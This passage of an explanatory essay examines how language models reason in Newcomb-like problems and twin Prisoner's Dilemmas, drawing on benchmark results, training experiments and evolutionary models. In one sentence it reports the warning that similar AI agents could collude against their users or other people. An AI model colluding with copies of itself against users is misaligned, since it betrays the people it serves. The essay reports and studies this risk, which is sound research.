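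The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0 percent means everyone defected and 100 percent means everyone cooperated.

| Source of the questions | Score from agreement between answers | Score from models' judgment of answers and explanations | Score from models' judgment of explanations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 43% | 55% | 62% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% | 80% |
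| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| Hard academic exam | 2% | 62% | 57% |

Agreement on the moral dilemmas and the personality test recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation and below contracts, two mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested with different models. The exam produced almost no cooperation because the models' answers differed so much. When the models judged one another's explanations of the same exam, they considered themselves much more alike and cooperated far more often.

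These averages don't show which models gained. If GPT 5.4 mini always defects, as it did in the earlier test, and the other four models always cooperate, the group achieves exactly 80 percent of the possible gain, the highest figure in the table. But GPT 5.4 mini gets 3 points from each partner, and the partner gets nothing. Even if another model shares GPT 5.4 mini's views on moral dilemmas, its own cooperation is not evidence that GPT 5.4 mini will cooperate. An evidential reasoner who understood this would defect against GPT 5.4 mini despite the group's high score.

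### Similar reasoning or the same name?

Models might also cooperate with copies of themselves because they favor their own kind. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that models contributed differently to a repeated public goods game when told that they were playing against themselves instead of another AI agent. From that instruction, a model learns both who its partner is and how the partner is likely to think.

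In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves out of favoritism or because they expect the copies to choose as they do. They told seven models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and analysed more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice would match their own as with a copy whose choice would match. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore a response to the expected link between the choices, as EDT would recommend.

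The same tendency could lead similar agents to collude against their users or other people, as Kundu and colleagues warn.

The seven models varied considerably, however. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" made some model families more cooperative and others less. This would make sense if some models interpret rationality as respecting dominance and others as taking the link into account. Given a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios, the researchers' method could still explain about half the variation in its choices in new ones.

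### Why planning agents might cooperate

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on large models settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. This seems at first to contradict the finding that recent models nearly always defect in a single game.

Meulemans and colleagues apply their theory of agents that predict their own acts. In this theory, if a partner has behaved much as the agent would have, the agent's plan to cooperate is evidence that the partner plans to cooperate too. They argued in their earlier paper that such an agent can use its own plans to predict what a similar agent will do, even in a situation new to both.

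The models that defect in single games see the payoffs and the rules but nothing about their partner. According to Kundu and colleagues, the planning agents can see either the full history of their games with the partner or a record of how both agents played against the same scripted characters. Kundu and colleagues' own experiment has one round and no history, but it does provide a score, and most of their models cooperated when the score was high. Information about the partner can therefore make models cooperate when they would otherwise defect, even if the game is never repeated.

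Planning may also affect whether a model cooperates. A model asked for an immediate answer can repeat the textbook argument for defecting. A model that works out the likely result of each act has to predict what its partner will do. If that prediction depends on what the model itself plans to do, cooperating will look better.

A history of play can also support cooperation for purely causal reasons. If more rounds remain, a model may cooperate to avoid retaliation or to influence its partner's later behavior. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which agents learned to cooperate because each took into account how its own actions would shape the other's learning, which an agent can do whether or not it resembles its partner.

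Affonso's experiments show that repetition can greatly change how often a model cooperates. Twenty-five models played 38 kinds of game, including ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57 percent of the time in these repeated games, although it always defects in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game when nobody mentions similarity. Cooperation rates for the 25 models ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

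The final round is the most informative because nobody can retaliate afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. A causal reasoner that had been cooperating for the sake of later rounds would behave this way. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that it mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning. Opus may also not have thought ahead to the end of the game. A belief that its partner would choose as it did could produce the same behavior, so defection in the final round is stronger evidence against evidential reasoning than cooperation is for it.

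The records of play against scripted characters are a more promising test, because they can show whether two agents are similar before they meet. If the agents then played each other only once, neither could be repaying the other or protecting a relationship. The evidence for evidential reasoning would be strongest if the agents cooperated when their records were alike and defected when the records differed, even when both records were equally cooperative.

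### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. The research group Epoch AI describes a version called DTBench, which has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer and test whether a model understands the theories. In the other 130, the model gives its own view, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In one question, two exact copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one chooses first but the other doesn't see its choice.

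According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an essay on LessWrong, the 2024 study found that models better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were also more likely to take one box. Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Kundu and colleagues quote the card's finding that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT.

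Favorable to EDT in this sense mostly means unfavorable to CDT. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of the system card, Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. Excluding flawed questions, there were 17, and EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them. The results therefore can't show whether a model prefers EDT or FDT.

Cooper also points out that 16 of the answers that didn't fully agree with EDT came from questions that partly measure something else. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a new agent will learn to act more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The scoring counts this as the CDT answer, but a model that favors EDT could also answer no. The published score therefore probably understates how often Opus 4.7 sides with EDT.

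EDT and FDT give different answers to some questions, at least if one ignores the tickle defence. In the *Smoking Lesion*, a condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking is harmless. As with the parasite that makes people fond of cats, a naive evidential reasoner doesn't smoke, while CDT and FDT recommend smoking if one enjoys it.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the early-2026 models in its test took one box and chose to smoke. This combination fits FDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, but not CDT or naive EDT. But the models are not completely consistent. Opus 4.7 chose the answer that corresponds to not smoking on a disguised version of the Smoking Lesion in the 2024 question set.

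Newer models state more definite preferences when asked to choose between decision theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. This may reflect their training data as much as their reasoning, because online discussions of these puzzles often favor FDT and its relatives. Training data could also explain the link between capability and one-boxing. More capable models may have found better arguments, but they are also newer and were trained on different data.

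Stated views are also an unreliable guide to whether a model will cooperate. In Affonso's repeated games, cooperation did not rise steadily as models became more capable, which it should have done if disliking CDT were enough to produce it. It rose from 8 to 57 percent over successive versions of Google's small models but fell from 50 to 1.5 percent over successive versions of OpenAI's. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

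Kimi K2.6's views on decision theory can be compared with its choices. When it sided against CDT, it mostly favored theories such as FDT or UDT rather than EDT. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, it cooperated with partners it was told were similar enough. Its views moved toward CDT after further training in games like the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

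## Which way of reasoning does competition select?

Training changed Kimi K2.6's views on decision theory. If it often does this to models, the way AI systems reason may depend more on what their training rewards than on philosophical argument. Evolution and markets could similarly favor some kinds of reasoner. To predict how a population will behave in the long run, we need to know which kinds become more common.

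### Meeting one's own kind

In the 1990s Brian Skyrms, the philosopher who modelled how evidential reasoners deliberate, showed that cooperation can spread through an evolving population if cooperators meet one another often enough, even though defection strictly dominates cooperation. The individuals in such a model don't have to reason. Each cooperates or defects, and those with higher payoffs leave more descendants.

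Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability *a*, called the *assortment*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, the standard payoffs give:

- Cooperators: 2 × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*) − 1
- Defectors: 2 × (1 − *a*)*x*

Cooperators therefore earn 2*a* − 1 more than defectors, whatever *x* is, so cooperation spreads if *a* is above 1/2. At *a* = 0.6, if 1 percent of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.21 on average and defectors earn 0.01.

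This is the same threshold as for the similarity *b*. EDT also uses this calculation, because the average payoff of cooperators is the payoff an agent should expect on learning that it cooperates. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. A tendency to help relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper.

The result shows which act spreads, but not which way of reasoning produces it. Evolution could produce the same cooperation by making animals care about their relatives, and a causal reasoner who cares enough about the other player also cooperates. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that superrationality did not evolve to any great extent, and that ordinary causal cooperation matters more on Earth. People usually have other evidence about what those around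 them will do, so their own choice gives them less new evidence about it.

### Recognising a fellow reasoner

An agent that reasons can cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) has FDT agents compete directly with followers of other theories in an evolving population. Topper reports that FDT does well in classical games as well as in the puzzles its inventors used to argue for it.

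Topper's account of FDT makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a good decision procedure is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same problem, though that output may be an instruction to toss a coin. The second is that the agent has all the relevant information about the other players, so it would know whether they also use FDT.

To see how much this matters, suppose that players meet at random and that FDT agents always recognise one another. Two FDT agents get 1 each, and every other pair defects and gets 0, so FDT spreads however rare it is at first. Now suppose that FDT agents mistake a causal reasoner for one of their own with probability *m*. If they make up a fraction *x* of the population, the average payoffs are:

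- FDT agents: *x* − (1 − *x*)*m*
- Causal reasoners: 2*xm*

FDT agents now do better only if *x* is above *m*/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 10 percent, they must already make up more than a ninth of the population. If *m* is 50 percent, they can never do better. FDT's success therefore depends on how hard it is for a defector to pass as an FDT agent.

An agent can also choose well by its own standards and still become less common. Suppose *m* and *x* are both 10 percent. When an FDT agent identifies another agent as FDT, it is right 53 percent of the time, which is just enough for FDT to recommend cooperating. FDT agents then average 0.01 each, compared with 0 if they all defected. But causal reasoners average 0.02 by exploiting FDT agents that mistakenly cooperate with them. The causal reasoners become more common because selection depends on having a higher payoff than others, which is not what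 FDT aims at when it seeks a high payoff.

### Training Kimi to defect

The training of Kimi K2.6 also rewarded relative success. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes the experiment, which used *reinforcement learning*. This kind of training scores a model's answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers wrote 32 games in which Kimi faced another instance of itself that had received the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each choose whether to hold their price or cut it. Most games either used the standard payoffs or gave a lone defector 10 instead of 2.

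Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The grade for an answer was the average payoff that its act would earn against the other 15. Training then made an answer more likely if its grade was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. With the standard payoffs, suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate:

- Each cooperating answer faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1))/15 = −0.07.
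- Each defecting answer faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 1.07.

The average is 0.5, so training makes defecting more likely. Defectors lead cooperators by 1.13 points whatever the mix of answers. In Skyrms's terms, the assortment is slightly negative because no answer is paired with itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does.

The group's average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so the average falls as training makes defection more common. Early in training, Kimi held the price in one answer to the market stall game, reasoning that the other stall would do whatever it did. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi argued that slashing the price was the dominant choice and that the other instance would see this too.

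The training also affected what Kimi said about decision theory in general. When asked 1,000 times to name the correct theory, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, so the change went well beyond the games in training.

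The new view was not very stable, however. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi's answer was yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterward. But when they asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in that game, Kimi's answer was no in all 20 attempts before training and all 20 afterward.

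The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the games to make it easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents may push models toward CDT much more weakly and noisily, but there may be far more of it. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect easily by training for the attitudes they want.

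### Would an FDT agent have defected too?

One commenter who prefers FDT thinks FDT should probably recommend defecting in this experiment. Another points out that the prompts describe a game in which both players can gain, but training put the answers in a contest that they could not all win. If all 16 answers cooperate, each gets a grade of 1, which is also the average, so training reinforces none of them. Training also reinforces none of them if all 16 defect. An agent that cared about which behavior training reinforced would therefore gain nothing from joint cooperation.

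EDT might recommend defecting as well, even to an agent that cares only about the points in the prompt. Two instances of Kimi share a probability of cooperating, but each answer is a separate random draw. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, it would learn nothing more about the other instance from its own choice. If it thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of the other cooperating would be 2/3 if Kimi cooperated and 1/3 if it defected. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only when those two chances differ by more than 50 percentage points, so it would still recommend defecting. The difference is large enough only if Kimi expects its probability to be close to either 0 or 1, without knowing which.

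Rewarding defection did make Kimi more favorable to CDT, but given these objections, the shift is poor evidence that CDT is the better guide in a twin dilemma. Kimi may simply associate CDT with defecting, as the first commenter suggests.

This kind of training could not teach defection to a model that always cooperated, because there would be no defecting answers to reinforce. The researchers suggest teaching a model to pick the policy that it would want all its instances to follow. With the standard payoffs, that policy is to always cooperate. But if a lone defector gets 4, the best shared policy is to cooperate only 75 percent of the time, and training can then reinforce the defecting answers in the other 25 percent.

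### Rewarding acts or rewarding policies

The Kimi result fits earlier theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied simpler learners that estimate the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. The opaque box holds 10 points with that same probability, *y*, and the transparent box always holds 5:

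- One box: 10*y*
- Both boxes: 10*y* + 5

A learner that always takes one box earns 10 each time, and one that always takes both earns 5. But at any given *y*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers *y*, and it ends up earning 5 each time.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the learner still takes is a best act given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. The learner can therefore settle only on defecting in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, but on either act in the Stag Hunt.

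The proof requires the learner to keep trying every act. A learner that stopped taking both boxes too early could take one box forever, because it would never discover the extra 5 points. Bell and colleagues also did not cover the type of training used on Kimi, which adjusts the probabilities of answers without estimating a value for each act. That training had a similar outcome.

Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which. This experiment may show that careful driving is better. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers start cutting them off. The experiment missed this effect of having a careful policy because it compared the two acts while the car's reputation stayed the same.

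Experimenting can teach an agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) to defect. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Scott Garrabrant in which an EDT agent plays against a similar agent that tries to imitate it. The first agent occasionally defects at random to learn what happens. Its opponent can't predict these random defections, so they turn out well for the first agent, which concludes that defecting is to its advantage. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and both end up worse off.

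Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that an agent will act as EDT recommends if it repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. In a series of Newcomb problems with a reliable predictor, taking one box pays far more on average, so the agent learns to take one box. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They report that the algorithms arrived at the solution with the highest expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem, as Nozick uses the term, means taking one box.

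The two results, both of which Oesterheld worked on, are compatible. In the 2018 argument, the reward after each act reflects how well the predictor foresaw that act. In the later paper, the reward depends on the learner's policy, which is the same whichever act the learner draws from it, so comparing acts does not reveal the benefit of a better policy. A learner that assigned values to whole policies would find it.

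The Kimi experiment could have gone the other way for the same reason. Suppose researchers make many slightly different versions of a model, have each play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma only against exact copies of itself, and keep the highest-scoring versions. With the standard payoffs, a version that cooperates with probability *y* scores *y* on average, so this procedure favors cooperation. Commenters on the experiment propose a method of this kind, known as *evolution strategies*. The payoffs and the similarity of the players are unchanged, but training now compares versions of the model instead of answers from one version.

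| What training compares | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts drawn from one policy** | defect | both boxes |
| **Whole policies, each facing its own copies or a prediction of itself** | cooperate | one box |
| **Acts, when the other side matches each act reliably enough** | cooperate | one box |

The overseer's own decision theory can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases it on how good they expect the result to be. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who follows EDT and learns only that the agent took one box will expect the million to be there and give a high score. Even a causal reasoner would then take one box, because doing so causes the high score.

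### Groups and markets

Another commenter on the Kimi experiment compares it to evolution within a single population, where defectors take over. If there are many populations, those with more cooperators earn more and may replace the others. The commenter asks which effect is stronger.

Whether cooperators do better than defectors depends on how much the rate of cooperation differs between populations. Suppose there are two populations of equal size, and individuals meet only members of their own. If 80 percent of one population and 20 percent of the other cooperate, the average payoff across both is 0.36 for cooperators and 0.64 for defectors. At 90 and 10 percent, cooperators average 0.64 and defectors 0.36. Cooperators do better only if the rates are at least about as far apart as 85 and 15 percent. The share of defectors also keeps growing within each population, so the difference between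 populations will not last unless new populations keep forming or successful ones replace the rest.

Markets can provide some of this selection between groups. A customer who runs a thousand copies of a model cares about their combined results and will avoid a model whose copies get in each other's way. One commenter on the Kimi experiment therefore expects AI companies to have huge commercial incentives to make their systems coordinate, at least with one another.

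A second commenter replies that these incentives would only teach models to cooperate where cooperation is rewarded, not to reason sensibly about decision theory in other cases. The first commenter answers that training a model to cooperate with its twin would probably also move it toward EDT or FDT, since those are the main theories it has learned that support cooperating. Kimi's shift makes this plausible, because training on a narrow set of games also changed its answers to abstract questions. But a company's gains from coordination among its own systems give it no reason to make them cooperate with a rival's.

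So far, more capable models have been less favorable to CDT. One commenter who helped develop DTBench thinks this shows only that AI companies are not yet doing much of the training that would push models toward CDT. Another commenter suggests that models' behavior might be moving toward CDT even though their stated views are not. Researchers could check this by testing models on real decisions instead of asking for their opinions.

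### When a causal reasoner rewrites itself

A causal reasoner may abandon CDT without outside selection. Suppose that on Monday it can rewrite its own decision rule, and on Wednesday it will face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines it on Tuesday, becoming a one-boxer on Monday causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends the change. But if the predictor examined it on Sunday, the contents of the box are already fixed, so becoming a one-boxer would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

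The agent will therefore adopt a rule to take one box if the prediction came after Monday's change and both boxes if it came before. Writers on decision theory call the result *son-of-CDT*. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* notes that such an agent would still take both boxes after an earlier prediction, even if the predictor could foresee the change. The commenter concludes that a causal reasoner has no real way to fix itself.

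The same rule applies to twins. The agent will cooperate with copies made after it rewrites itself on Monday, as Soares and Fallenstein's example implies, but it will defect against a twin that separated from it on Sunday. It will defect even if the twin rewrites itself in exactly the same way on Monday, because each treats the other's new rule as something it cannot affect. Neither therefore has a causal reason to include cooperation with the other in its own rule.

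Causal theorists often use self-modification to defend their theory. *Newcomb University* discusses Causey, a causal reasoner whose choices keep leading to electric shocks. One reply on Causey's behalf is that everyone can agree Causey would benefit from becoming a different sort of person before meeting the device, so the mistake may lie in failing to change rather than in the later choices.

This defense is less convincing for agents that cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines the claim that if a decision rule leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. He finds that the claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Whether or not the claim is right, competition still selects against agents that lose resources because they can't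 bind themselves.

### Has CDT been outcompeted?

Chris Leong argues in the comments on DiGiovanni's essay that if causal reasoners often turn themselves into FDT agents, then CDT is, broadly, being outcompeted. DiGiovanni disagrees, arguing that competition favors agents whose visible character leads others to treat them well, and that a causal reasoner has every reason to become such an agent. In his view, competition does not favor acts that would have helped only if someone could have observed the agent's policy, such as paying in a counterfactual mugging that the agent had no chance to prepare for.

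DiGiovanni compares this with *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist may decide to always keep promises, because people who calculate each time do more harm. They are still a consequentialist, because they follow the rule for its consequences. Likewise, a causal reasoner that adopts a cooperative rule for its effects is still guided by CDT.

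The commenter interstice disagrees with DiGiovanni, arguing that a causal reasoner can't foresee every situation in which a commitment would have helped it. Interstice concludes that the reasoner must either make a very broad commitment to act as a non-causal theory recommends or end up with fewer resources than agents that already act that way.

Part of this dispute is about what to call the modified agent, but the agents also get different results in the case of the twins who separated on Sunday. Two causal reasoners who rewrite themselves on Monday get 0 each when they meet, while two FDT agents get 1 each. If such meetings were common, FDT agents would gain resources that their rivals could not have won through any later commitment. DiGiovanni's position is therefore strongest if such meetings are rare, or if the twins have changed so much since Sunday that their choices are no longer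 closely linked.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, doubts that the process would begin with a causal reasoner, because a system about to settle on a decision theory has probably not been following CDT consistently. The first definite rule it adopts might already be a successor to FDT.
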